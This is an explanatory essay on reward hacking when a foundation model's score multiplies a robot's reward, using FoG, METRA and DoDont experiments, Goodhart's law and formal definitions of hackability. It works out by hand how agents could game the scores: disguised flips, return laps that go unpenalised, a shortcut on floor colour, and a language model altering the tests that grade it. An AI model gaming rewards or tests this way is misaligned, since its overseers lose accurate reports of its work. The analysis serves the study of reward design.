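# Reward hacking when a foundation model scores an agent: can re-weighted rewards still be gamed?

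## What it means to game a score

Reward hacking happens when a machine-learning system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. When the score comes from a foundation model, a large neural network trained on broad collections of text or images, this can happen because the model sometimes scores behavior incorrectly and training can reinforce the error. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. A simulated robot called the "cheetah" earns reward for covering ground. With only this reward, it learns to roll and flip, which could damage a real machine. To discourage this, an image model compares pictures of the robot with two descriptions, one of an agent standing normally and the other of an agent flipping over. The robot keeps the reward for its movement if the picture is closer to the first description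 and gets nothing if it is closer to the second.

The image model's score multiplies the reward for moving, so a robot that holds a perfect posture on the spot earns zero. The robot could still game the score with a flip that looks like a stand in the images. If such a flip exists, covers ground quickly and turns up during training, the robot earns full reward for behaviour that the image model should have ruled out. Ideas older than foundation models help explain how far multiplying by a score protects against this.

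### True and proxy rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes a state, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions, usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each available action. Training runs the policy and adjusts the network so that actions that tended to precede high rewards become more likely. The aim is to maximise the policy's value, J(π), which is the total reward that policy π earns on average, usually with later rewards counting for less. A language model fits the same scheme, with the prompt as the state and the written answer as the action.

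The true reward would measure what the designers had in mind, but for most tasks nobody can write it down. For the cheetah, it would have to cover speed, wear on the joints, and anything else an owner would object to on seeing it. The agent instead trains on a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the true one. A proxy can be wrong and still harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Every value is off, but the ranking of outputs is still correct, so the output with the highest proxy reward is also the best one. A proxy does damage when its errors favour the wrong behaviour.

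To measure reward hacking, researchers need a version of the true reward that they keep out of training. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) uses one for an arithmetic task in which a language model submits a solution and the test file that will grade it. The proxy reward is based on the submitted tests, which the model may have altered. A "gold" reward is based on the original tests, and the difference between the average proxy and gold rewards is the rate of hacking.

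*AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts known cases into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the reward is flawed, and the fix is to change what earns reward. In the second, the reward is reasonable, but a bug or omission in the environment lets the agent bypass the challenge, and the fix is to change the environment. A disguised flip is the first kind, while the altered test file could be either.

Designers use foundation models to score agents because writing rewards by hand takes a lot of expert effort, and some goals can't be written that way at all. Yang and colleagues wanted a humanoid robot to move in a "twisted" posture, which people recognise easily but can hardly describe in joint angles. They used CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with text, so the designer could supply a phrase instead of a formula. In chatbot training, the scorer is more often a reward model, a network fitted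 to people's judgements of answers. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model's scores are at best correlated with how well the chatbot performs. Both kinds of scorer produce false positives, which are bad outcomes with good ratings. Scattered false positives are mostly noise, but a blind spot, a kind of outcome that the scorer systematically misjudges, is more serious because an agent can return to it at will.

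### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that any observed statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The version most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is later; Lambert credits it to a 1996 essay by Hoskin. Neither wording explains why the collapse occurs. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, and Garrabrant illustrated them with basketball in MIRI's *New paper* (2018), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute:

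- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for lucky noise. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer would probably play worse than the best player, who stands 6 ft 3.
- Extremal: at extreme values the proxy and the goal no longer go together as they did in the ordinary range. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 ft 11, needed leg braces to walk.
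- Causal: the proxy and the goal correlate, but pushing up the proxy does nothing for the goal. Someone who wants to be taller notices that tall people play well, and takes up basketball.
- Adversarial: someone with other aims learns what the proxy is and games it. Aspiring players lie about their height.

How much harm it does to select on a proxy depends on the proxy's error. Suppose the proxy is the sum of the goal and an error, which are independent and follow the same bell curve. A candidate with a proxy value of 4 then has an expected goal value of 2, and one with a proxy value of 6 has an expected goal value of 3. Selecting harder still improves the goal, but only by half as much as the proxy. If the error instead has a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are not especially rare, the highest proxy values consist mostly of error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's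 law, with an application to value alignment* that, depending on the tail of the error, over-optimising the proxy is either useless for the goal (which they call the weak law) or harmful to it (the strong law).

Extremal failures are also harder to predict. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional and extremal variants to interpolation and extrapolation. A proxy may work well everywhere it has been checked, then fail abruptly when optimisation leaves that range. I think extremal failure is fairly obviously the variant to worry about when an image model is the scorer, since a simulated robot can get into positions unlike anything in the photographs the model learned from.

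The adversarial variant can apply to an agent in training, even though the agent has no aims of its own at the outset. Manheim and Garrabrant include a version called the "cobra effect", in which the regulator creates the opponent by rewarding the metric. The name comes from a story about colonial India, where the British authorities paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Reinforcement learning on a proxy reward creates an opponent in the same way from the first step, and the agent's search then finds whichever regressional, extremal or causal failure earns the most reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, a conference paper, reports that optimising an imperfect proxy often lowers true performance beyond some critical point, across a wide range of environments. Training past that point is called over-optimisation.

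### When a proxy is hackable

Goodhart's law is a tendency. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, replaced it with a definition that permits proofs. A proxy is hackable, relative to a true reward and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy raises it while lowering the true reward. If no such change exists, the proxy is unhackable.

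Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse outcome above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms on the proxy (1 against 0) but lower on the true reward (1 against 2). A proxy that ignores differences in value between rooms can also be hackable or unhackable, depending on the values. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, giving 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom scores higher than cleaning the kitchen on the proxy (2 against 1) but is worth less (2.5 against 3).

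All of this assumes that the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. If it can choose at random, the first, safe proxy fails too. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else earns 0.5 on both rewards, while one that always cleans just the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is trivial, giving every policy the same value, or the two rank all policies identically.

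The reason is geometrical. Each policy has a set of counts for how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The policy's value is the sum of these counts weighted by the rewards, so each reward function defines a direction in the space of counts. Unless two reward functions define the same direction, some step in this space raises the value under one and lowers it under the other. Any set of policies with volume has room for such a step. Policies with close to the best possible proxy reward form such a set, as do nearly deterministic policies, so restricting attention to either does not rule out gaming.

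For a finite list of policies, by contrast, a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists, provided the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds this condition as a small correction to the finite-policy theorem. It also derives the impossibility theorem again from a more general result.

The impossibility result shows only that the proxy and true rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, not that training would ever move from one policy to the other. The definition is also symmetric, so a policy with low proxy reward and very high true reward makes a proxy hackable just as a harmful exploit does. Skalse and colleagues illustrate how improbable such a policy can be by remarking that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. They write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking",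 and cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

The theorem also doesn't measure harm. It treats a reversal worth a thousandth of a point the same as a disaster. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object that knowing a proxy is hackable does not reveal whether the resulting policy is beneficial, detrimental or catastrophic. Laidlaw and colleagues have proposed a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates in symbols. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does. This is closer to what an engineer wants to know, which is whether it would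 have been better not to train. Marklund and colleagues find this definition incomplete as well, because the reference policy can be chosen freely and may itself be very good, and because comparison with a single policy doesn't provide a scale for how bad the result is.

Almost any score from a foundation model will be hackable in the strict sense, whether or not it is multiplied by another factor. The useful questions are therefore which exploits increase a given reward and how easily training finds them.

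### Four ways a score can enter a reward

Here b is the base reward, such as the ground covered in one step, and s is the scorer's rating, between 0 and 1. The table uses invented numbers to show three behaviours of the cheetah under a scorer that makes no serious mistake.

| Use of the score | Reward | Standing still (b = 0, s = 0.9) | Flipping forward (b = 1, s = 0.2) | Running (b = 1, s = 0.9) |
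| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole reward | r = s | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Added | r = b + s | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Multiplied | r = s × b | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Gate | r = b if s > 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When the score is the whole reward, standing still earns as much as running and is much easier to learn. Yang and colleagues trained one agent this way, and it learned static postures. Adding the score to the reward for progress makes running the best choice, but flipping still earns more than standing upright, so a robot that discovers flipping first has an incentive to keep flipping. The designer can shift the balance by putting a weight on s, but must then find the right weight. Multiplying the two gives a re-weighted reward, which is zero without progress and small without a good rating; a gate is the all-or-nothing version of this.

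The cheetah's reward is r = f × b, where f is 1 for an approved picture and α for any other. Setting α to 0 makes f a gate, so disapproved movements earn nothing. Setting it to 1 removes the scorer's influence, and values in between discount disapproved movements. Damani and colleagues instead use a verifier, a program that tests whether an answer is correct, to gate a learned score. A correct answer earns a second network's estimate of how likely it is that a human wrote it, and a wrong answer earns nothing.

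### Distance from the starting policy

Designers can also limit how far training moves the policy, whatever the reward. The usual measure is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For each thing the trained policy does, take the logarithm of how much more probable it has become than it was under the starting policy, and average these over what the trained policy now does. With two possible outcomes, whose first has probability q before training and p after it, this comes to

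KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Suppose a robot starts by going left or right with equal probability. If training leaves it unchanged, the divergence is 0. If it comes to go right 90% of the time, the divergence is about 0.37, and if it always goes right, 0.69. The divergence is larger when the behaviour was rare before training. If the robot used to go right 1% of the time and now does so half the time, the divergence is 1.61. If it had never gone right before, the divergence would be infinite.

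Language-model training often subtracts a multiple of this number from the reward, as Damani and colleagues do, so that the policy is rewarded for moving away from its starting point only if the gain outweighs the penalty. The penalty doesn't depend on whether a change is good or bad. Wahi stresses that a policy can change a lot in ways the scorer judges accurately, or change very little and find an exploit close to its starting behavior. In the example above, switching from making a disguised flip half the time to always making it moves the robot a distance of 0.69, less than half the distance for taking up a rare and useful movement half the time.

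## Robot skills learned from rewards multiplied by a foundation model's score

The cheetah robot learned to roll and flip without being given a task. Its training method, METRA, rewards a robot for getting far from where it started in as many different directions as possible. Yang and colleagues' method, FoG (Foundation model Guided), multiplies that reward by a foundation model's score. FoG mostly worked, but it is less clear whether this was because the scorer was good or because the robots never reached situations it would have scored wrongly.

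### A reward for getting somewhere

Unsupervised skill discovery trains a robot before anyone has chosen a task for it. The robot is meant to learn a range of behaviours, or skills, from which a later controller can pick. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, describe problems with earlier approaches. Some rewarded a robot for skills that a second network could tell apart, so the robot could earn the reward by standing still in slightly different ways. Others rewarded any state the robot had not been in before, but a robot with many joints can spend its whole training trying new joint angles.

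METRA learns a kind of map instead. A network φ turns each state of the robot into a point, and the points for two consecutive states may lie at most 1 apart. At the start of an episode the program draws a random direction z on this map and keeps it until the episode ends. Each z stands for one skill. When the robot goes from state s to state s′, it earns

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z,

which is how far its point has moved in direction z (multiplied by the length of z, if that isn't 1). Suppose the point moves from (3.0, 1.0) to (3.8, 1.2). A robot with z = (1, 0) earns 0.8 for this step, one with z = (0, 1) earns 0.2, and one with z = (−1, 0) loses 0.8. Over an episode the steps add up to the distance between the first point and the last, so walking in circles earns nothing.

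The map and the policy train together. Because of the limit on step length, the map can place two states far apart only if the robot needs many steps to get from one to the other. A robot can bend a leg in a few steps but needs many to cross the floor, so the map mostly records the robot's position and little about its posture. As a result, a robot that rolls across the floor gets as much reward as one that runs the same distance.

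### From videos to a foundation model

Before FoG, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) had already multiplied METRA's reward by a score in *Do's and Don'ts*. Their method, DoDont, uses four videos of desirable behaviour and four of undesirable behaviour to train a classifier to tell which kind of video a pair of consecutive frames came from. It then multiplies METRA's reward by the classifier's output, a number between 0 and 1, which takes one extra line of code. When the desirable videos showed running and the undesirable ones showed rolling or flipping, both a simulated cheetah and a four-legged robot called Quadruped learned to run without the dangerous movements. Under METRA alone, Quadruped had mostly learned to roll.

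Kim and colleagues also tried adding the classifier's output to METRA's reward instead of multiplying the two, in a test where they declared the left half of the cheetah's track hazardous. They tried several weights, and none of the sums matched the product, although they concede that a carefully tuned weight might have. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, add a learned reward for relevance to two rewards for variety, with a relevance weight that starts at zero and grows as human labels come in. Their cheetah learns backflips as well as running, and they present this as a success, so whether a flip counts as a fault depends on what the designer wants.

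DoDont's weakness is the effort needed to make its videos. To film good running for *Do's and Don'ts*, Kim and colleagues first trained expert robots for more than two million steps on the true task reward, which skill discovery is supposed to do without. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) points to a similar burden in methods that need a varied set of reference motions, and proposes a few lines of game rules as a guide that takes less work to produce.

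FoG replaces the videos with a foundation model. The reward becomes

r = f(s′) × (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z,

where f(s′) is the weight, 1 or α, for the state the robot has just reached. Yang and colleagues argue that this amounts to changing the distance that METRA maximises. They set α to 0 in their main experiments, so f was a gate. It came from one of two sources, depending on whether the robot's state was a list of numbers or a picture.

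When the robot's state was a set of numbers, they described the robot and those numbers to ChatGPT or Claude and asked for a short Python function. The function for a robot called HalfCheetah checks whether the front of its body has tilted by more than 90 degrees. The function for the four-legged Ant, which had to stay out of the south, checks whether its y-coordinate is above 0. The chatbot isn't used after that, so the robot trains against a fixed rule that a person can read.

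It pays to read it. The published HalfCheetah function returns 1 when the robot *has* flipped, so somebody must reverse it before it can multiply a reward. The copy in the appendix ignores the sign of the angle, but the copy in a figure of an earlier version of the paper by Yang and colleagues does not, and would pass a robot that had turned over in the negative direction. This would be a blind spot. There is no sign that training found it: in three runs the FoG robot never flipped, while the METRA robot flipped 56%, 56% and 83% of the time. (If the count of flips relied on the same function, of course, it would have missed them too.)

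When states are images, CLIP is the scorer. It turns an image or a sentence into a list of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between two lists measures how well they match. For the image-based cheetah, the descriptions were "The simulated two-leg robot stands normally" and "The simulated two-leg robot flips over", and f is 1 when the first has the higher cosine with the image. To save time, CLIP scores every second state and the next state reuses that score, but training still takes about 1.5 times as long as METRA.

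### What the robots learned

Yang and colleagues ran each experiment three times with different random seeds. The table gives their results for the picture-based cheetah. DoDont+ is their variant of DoDont in which CLIP relabels the video frames. METRA+ replaces the classifier with a hand-written formula that subtracts a penalty for flipping from the reward for running. LSD is an older method related to METRA that measures straight-line distance between states.

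| Agent | Reward | Episodes with a flip | Ground covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METRA | METRA's own | over 70% | wide |
| DoDont+ | METRA's × classifier trained on CLIP's labels | 50% | wide |
| DoDont | METRA's × classifier trained on eight videos | over 35% | wide |
| FoG | METRA's × CLIP's yes or no | fewest of these four | wide |
| METRA+ | METRA's × hand-written formula | rare | little |
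| LSD | straight-line distance | rare | little |
| Score only | CLIP's graded score | rare | little |

The last three agents avoided flips by hardly moving, so the flip count means little without the distance covered. Only FoG did well on both measures. METRA+'s failure matches what Kim and colleagues had seen with the same formula, where a running cheetah's body sometimes tips far enough to trigger the flip penalty, and the robot then has trouble learning to run at all.

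In a second set of experiments, Yang and colleagues declared the right side of the cheetah's track and the bottom-left of Quadruped's floor hazardous. CLIP can't tell left from right in these pictures, but the simulated floor changes colour from one end to the other, so the descriptions named colours, such as "The underneath plane is Green-Blue". The researchers measured performance as the safe ground covered minus the hazardous ground covered. FoG steered both robots towards the safe side and beat most of the alternatives. METRA+ did better still, and on the cheetah's track it avoided the hazardous side completely. Its hand-written formula is trivial here, giving 1 for safe ground and 0 for the rest. A foundation model is most useful as a scorer for tasks where nobody can write such a formula.

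A rule for posture is hard to write. Yang and colleagues trained a humanoid robot with "twisted" as the desirable description and "stretched" as the undesirable one. They picked ten skills at random from FoG and ten from METRA, paired them, and showed the videos to ten people, who chose the FoG robot as more twisted 90% of the time. In a variant called Puppet, where a string holds the humanoid upright, the aim was a running posture, and participants preferred FoG 70% of the time.

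People, not CLIP, supplied these ratings, so they are an outside check on the scorer. The check is weak, especially for Puppet. If each participant counts as one vote, seven or more out of ten would favour FoG by chance about 17% of the time, compared with about 1% for nine or more. The ratings also compared FoG with METRA, whose robot had received no instruction about posture, so a policy that had found an odd pose that CLIP overrates could still look more twisted than METRA's.

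In a simulated kitchen, a robot arm moved towards different areas depending on the description, but Yang and colleagues found no way to use the resulting skills for kitchen tasks.

### The classifier that went by the floor

DoDont's poor result on the cheetah is the closest thing to reward hacking in these experiments. Yang and colleagues trained its classifier until it labelled more than 97% of its examples correctly, but during skill learning it gave high scores to flips it hadn't seen before. The classifier had learned to rely on the colour of the ground, which happened to separate the desirable videos from the undesirable ones, and had learned little about the robot's body. A robot could therefore get a high score for flipping if the ground was the right colour.

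Kim and colleagues had warned about this in an appendix to their paper. They kept coloured floors out of the videos and the pictures that the classifier scored. METRA can't learn varied skills from pictures of a plain floor, because nothing in them indicates direction, so they gave the policy the robot's numerical state instead. Yang and colleagues removed this precaution to give DoDont and FoG the same inputs. The 35% therefore comes from testing DoDont under conditions its designers had avoided. This supports the claim that FoG needs less special setup, but it is weak evidence that DoDont fails when used as intended.

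The floor's colour was the signal the designers wanted when the goal was to avoid a place, but it was a shortcut around the goal when the agent was meant to avoid flips. CLIP had an advantage in the flip experiments because it had never trained on these videos and so couldn't have learned their accidental pattern. It may well have other blind spots.

Robots trained with METRA, which has no scorer, flipped in over 70% of episodes, and DoDont's faulty classifier roughly halved that rate. The remaining flips may be METRA's usual behavior in places where the classifier failed to discourage it, so these numbers don't establish that the DoDont robot exploited its classifier.

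Later work confirms how much depends on the scorer. Luan, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLIE*, also multiply METRA's reward by a weight. They compute the weight from how close a state lies, on METRA's map, to a few states with labels of good, neutral or bad. For most tasks they used 40 short labelled clips, with a programmed rule standing in for the human labeller. For comparison they ran DoDont with a classifier trained on similar labels, collected during training, instead of on expert videos. The score was again safe ground minus hazardous ground:

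| Weight on METRA's reward | Ant must head north | Ant must stay within a range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (METRA) | −1,426 | −1,247 |
| DoDont's classifier, few labels | 1,307 | −428 |
| COLLIE | 1,333 | 362 |
| Hand-designed | 1,381 | 621 |

All three weighted versions multiply the reward by a weight. On the first task, the choice of weight hardly mattered. On the second, the robot with DoDont's classifier covered more hazardous ground than safe ground. Luan and colleagues attribute DoDont's weaker results to its classifier being unstable with so few labels.

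They also tested HalfCheetah on a task that forbids flipping, where COLLIE scored 216, a hand-designed weight 210 and plain METRA 187. The gap is much smaller than the one Yang and colleagues found by counting flips on the same kind of robot. This is probably partly because the score counts stretches of track, so a robot that covers a lot of ground can score well even if it flips now and then.

### How strict the weight should be

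On the picture-based cheetah, Yang and colleagues tried α at 0, 0.5 and 0.8, and flips became more common as α rose. This is expected because, at 0.8, a flip that covers 30% more ground than a running stride still earns more reward (1.04 against 1).

On Quadruped, a less strict gate led to fewer flips and more movement. With α at 0, the stricter setting, the robot flipped in fewer than 20% of episodes but nearly always stayed close to its starting point. The earlier version of the paper gives the ground covered in the three runs as 12, 11 and 22. When Yang and colleagues raised α to 0.1, these numbers rose to 57, 53 and 92, and the robot stopped flipping altogether.

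Yang and colleagues say only that α = 0 can hurt exploration. The likely reason is that a four-legged robot tumbles a lot early in training, and with α = 0 it earns nothing for movement during a tumble, so training has almost nothing to reinforce. At α = 0.1, tumbling forward by ten units earns a reward of 1. That is enough to get the robot moving, and it can then discover that covering the same distance on its feet earns 10. Luan and colleagues instead start with a weight of 1 everywhere, which is plain METRA, and gradually shift it towards the labels during training.

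With either remedy, the designer still has to choose a setting. The best value of α was 0 for the cheetah and 0.1 for Quadruped, which Yang and colleagues could tell because they could count flips and measure ground covered. A designer who has only CLIP's score doesn't have these measurements to help choose α.

Requiring two things made the gate stricter. Yang and colleagues asked the cheetah to avoid flips and keep off the right side of the track, with f equal to 1 only when a picture passed both comparisons. The robot stopped flipping but ignored the second instruction. They report that a robot given several instructions may follow one and ignore the rest, or ignore them all and stay put, which they attribute to restricted exploration. The arithmetic partly supports this explanation. If an untrained robot passes each check half the time, independently, it passes both only a quarter of the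 time. It's harder to see why the robot entered the forbidden area, though the gate only withholds reward there and doesn't impose a penalty.

### Why graded scores barely differ

Yang and colleagues also tried a graded score in place of the yes or no. If c₁ is the picture's cosine with the desirable description and c₂ its cosine with the undesirable one, the graded score is

f = e^c₁ / (e^c₁ + e^c₂).

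Suppose that a picture of an upright robot has cosines of 0.25 and 0.22. Then f is 1 / (1 + e^−0.03), or about 0.51. If a picture of a flipped robot has the same two cosines swapped, f is about 0.49. The upright robot gets 3% more reward for the same distance, so flipping yields more reward if it covers 4% more ground. A yes-or-no score with α = 0.97 would create practically the same incentive, and α = 0.8 was already too lenient for the cheetah. As one would expect, the graded score did poorly at preventing flips.

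This flatness comes from the formula. CLIP ranked both pictures correctly in the example, and the yes-or-no rule would have given them 1 and 0. Multiplying the cosines by 100 before applying the formula would give about 0.95 and 0.05. So the experiment shows that a nearly constant weight does little, but not how a graded score with more contrast would perform. In a related Quadruped experiment, Kim and colleagues raised every classifier output below 0.5 to 0.5, so that the worst behaviour earned at least half as much as the best, and the robot took much longer to learn to run.

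The agent that trained on the score alone settled into static postures, and Yang and colleagues conclude that noisy scores are insufficient as a reward and should re-weight another one. The comparison with FoG is complicated because this agent differed in more than the missing METRA reward. It trained on the graded score, while FoG's formula used the yes-or-no version. Its desirable description was "running normally" instead of "stands normally", and it learned a single skill instead of many.

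With the cosines above, standing upright for a whole 200-step episode earns about 101.5 and lying upside down earns about 98.5, a difference easily lost in noise. Walking earns nothing extra in either position. With a yes-or-no score, the totals would have been 200 and 0. The robot might still have stood in place, since a frozen stride can look like running in a single picture, but the reward would have favored staying upright much more clearly. The experiment can't separate the benefit of multiplying from the benefit of a sharper score.

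### Random errors and systematic ones

CLIP makes many mistakes on these pictures. When Yang and colleagues used it to relabel the videos for DoDont+, about 70% of the labels were right. FoG still learned to run without flipping. To test how much error FoG could tolerate, they reversed the score at random with probability b during training. The agent flipped more often as b rose, but the distance it covered stayed at 29 units except at b = 0.5, where it fell to 26.7.

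A short calculation explains most of this. If the scorer is otherwise correct (α = 0), random reversals make the average score 1 − b for upright progress and b for flipping progress. At b = 0.1 these are 0.9 and 0.1, so the robot still gets nine times as much reward for upright progress. At b = 0.5 both are 0.5, so the score no longer distinguishes the two. The robot is then training on METRA's reward, halved on average, which explains why it covers nearly as much ground as before.

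Luan and colleagues ran a similar test, assigning random labels to states close to the border between safe and hazardous ground. The widest band of random labels lowered the score on the task of heading north by 19%, from 1,333 to 1,084, but hardly changed the score on the task of staying within a range.

Both tests use random errors, which a policy can do little to exploit. If a scorer wrongly approves 5% of flips at random, every way of flipping earns 5% of the full reward on average, and running earns far more. But if the robot can flip in twenty ways, all equally common at first, and the scorer always approves one of them and never the others, the error rate also starts at 5%. A robot that settles on the approved flip then earns the full reward every time, and the scorer is wrong about all of its flips. Adding random noise reveals almost nothing about consistent errors like this, which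 are the ones that matter for reward hacking.

Yang and colleagues did not test whether a trained policy exploits CLIP's mistakes. Their low flip counts are some evidence that it didn't, at least for the cheetah. If a flip that CLIP scored highly had been easy to find and faster than running, one of the three runs would probably have found it. However, the count covers only flips, so a robot that dragged itself along on its chest in a way that CLIP scored as standing would count as a success. They also report performance at the end of a fixed amount of training, so their results would not show a decline from an earlier peak, the usual sign of over-optimisation.

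The missing experiment would be easy to run in a simulator, which records the true angle of the robot's body at every step. One would take the policy at several points in training, collect the moments when the robot is upside down, and calculate the share of them that CLIP scores highly. A constant share would suggest that the remaining flips are ones training has not yet removed. If the share rose during training, the policy would be shifting towards upside-down positions that CLIP wrongly scores highly. The earlier version of the paper warned that agents may act in unexpected ways to maximise a foundation model's scores, but none of its experiments measured this.

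## How a multiplied reward can still be gamed

FoG's reward formula is simple enough to work out by hand which exploits would increase the reward. In the examples below, a robot earns r = f(s′) × b at each step, where b is its progress in an assigned direction (negative when it moves back) and f(s′) is again 1 for an approved state and α for any other. Unless stated otherwise, α is 0. The examples use invented distances and rewards, and they show only which behavior would earn the most, not what a robot would actually learn.

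### What multiplying prevents

A robot that stands still earns nothing under the multiplied reward, however much the scorer overrates its pose, because a pose earns reward only if the robot covers ground in it. Rocking back and forth in an approved pose also earns nothing, because the forward and backward steps cancel.

Multiplying the base reward by the weight also limits how much a robot can gain from the scorer's mistakes. The weight never exceeds 1, so a forward step can't earn more than its base reward. At worst, a robot that fools the scorer on every forward step gets the same reward it would have gotten from METRA without a scorer.

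This limit does not hold for backward steps, because b is negative there and multiplying it by a weight below 1 makes the loss smaller. A robot can therefore finish an episode with more reward than METRA would have given it for the same movements.

### A posture that the scorer always misreads

Suppose that a good gait makes 1.0 unit of progress per step and a bad, tumbling one makes 1.5. Suppose first that the scorer is wrong at random 20% of the time. The good gait passes on 80% of its steps and earns 0.8 per step on average, while the tumbling passes on 20% and earns 0.3. Over 200 steps, the totals average 160 and 60, with standard deviations of only about 6 and 8, so even a single episode nearly always ranks the two gaits correctly.

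Now suppose the scorer is right about everything except one tumbling posture, which it always classifies as upright. The good gait earns 1.0 per step and the tumbling earns 1.5. If that posture makes up a fifth of the bad pictures in a test set, the scorer still wrongly approves 20% of bad pictures, but the agent now earns more by tumbling than with the good gait.

If the scorer always approves the good gait, tumbling gets more reward than running once the scorer wrongly approves more than two-thirds of the tumbling steps (1.0/1.5). A bad gait that is slower than the good one, such as dragging along at 0.7 per step, gets less reward even if the scorer approves every step. Multiplying the rewards therefore keeps the scorer's mistakes about slow gaits from being exploited. I doubt this helps the cheetah much. It flipped in most episodes when METRA alone rewarded it for distance, so flipping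 is probably not a slow way for it to travel.

CLIP doesn't score every picture, so a robot that is upright at one check earns full reward until the next, whatever it does in between. Yang and colleagues found more flips when they spaced the checks further apart, although checking every 10th and every 20th picture gave similar results.

### A return trip that costs nothing

Suppose the robot is in a corridor 10 steps long. It runs upright to the far end and earns 10. Under METRA's own reward it should then stay there, because it would lose 10 by going back. Under the multiplied reward it can roll back upside down and lose α × 10 instead, then get up and run the corridor again for another 10. If α is 0, it earns 100 over ten laps in 200 steps, ten times as much as a robot that crosses once and stops. It spends half of that time upside down, which the scorer was meant to discourage, even though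 the scorer rated every step correctly.

A milder gate reduces the gain from each lap but doesn't remove it. At α = 0.1 each lap earns 9, for a total of 90. At α = 0.8 each lap earns 2, for a total of 20, still twice what the honest robot gets.

For a corridor of length L and an episode of T steps, and ignoring the steps spent turning over, a lap takes 2L steps and earns L − αL. The episode has room for T/(2L) laps, which together earn (1 − α)T/2. A single crossing earns L. Laps therefore pay when

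T > 2L / (1 − α).

With L = 10, that means more than 20 steps at α = 0 and more than 100 steps at α = 0.8. These figures are for laps that end back at the start. A robot that finishes at the far end gets ahead sooner, after (2 + α)L steps, because on its second outward run it only has to recover the αL it lost on the return. If turning over takes five steps at each end, a 200-step episode at α = 0 has room for six laps and one last crossing, which together earn 70.

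On open ground, a robot that runs straight ahead for 200 steps earns 200, while one that exploits the reward by running laps earns at most 100. Unpenalized return trips matter only where the robot runs out of room, which at α = 0 means it can cross its world in less than half an episode. A cheetah on a long track therefore has little reason to turn back, but a robot arm has limited reach, which makes it much more like the robot in the corridor.

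The same trick can work without relying on posture. Suppose the floor has a safe lane and a hazardous lane side by side. The robot runs forward along the safe lane and earns 10, then crosses over and returns along the hazardous lane without losing any reward. The shortest loop takes two steps. If the robot is in the hazardous area with the safe area just ahead, it earns 1 by stepping forward into the safe area and loses nothing by stepping back, because the weight in the hazardous area is 0.

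Something very similar happened in a real experiment, in which an agent was learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), quoted in Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. It rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point.

### Why some rewards cannot pay for loops

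In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) set out to explain failures like the one with the bicycle. They studied reward shaping, where a designer adds extra rewards to guide an agent that would otherwise learn too slowly, and asked which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged.

Klassen's slides illustrate this with a short path to a goal. Each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 100, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back earns −1, so the agent can gain 1 per round trip indefinitely by going back and forth. The remedy is to assign each position a number, called its potential (here 0, 3, 6 and 9), and add the change in potential instead of the fixed bonus. A step forward still earns 2, but a step back now earns −4, so a round trip totals −2, as it did before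 the bonus.

In general the added reward is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ is the potential and γ is the discount factor, the share of its value that a reward keeps when it arrives one step later. Over an episode, each state's potential appears once with a plus sign, on arrival, and once with a minus sign, on departure. These cancel, and only the potentials of the first and last states remain. If the potential of the last state is zero, which *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives as a condition for terminal states, then every policy that starts from state s loses the same amount, Φ(s). The ranking of policies stays as it was. This is one of the rare cases in which two different rewards are unhackable with respect to each other even when the agent may act at random.

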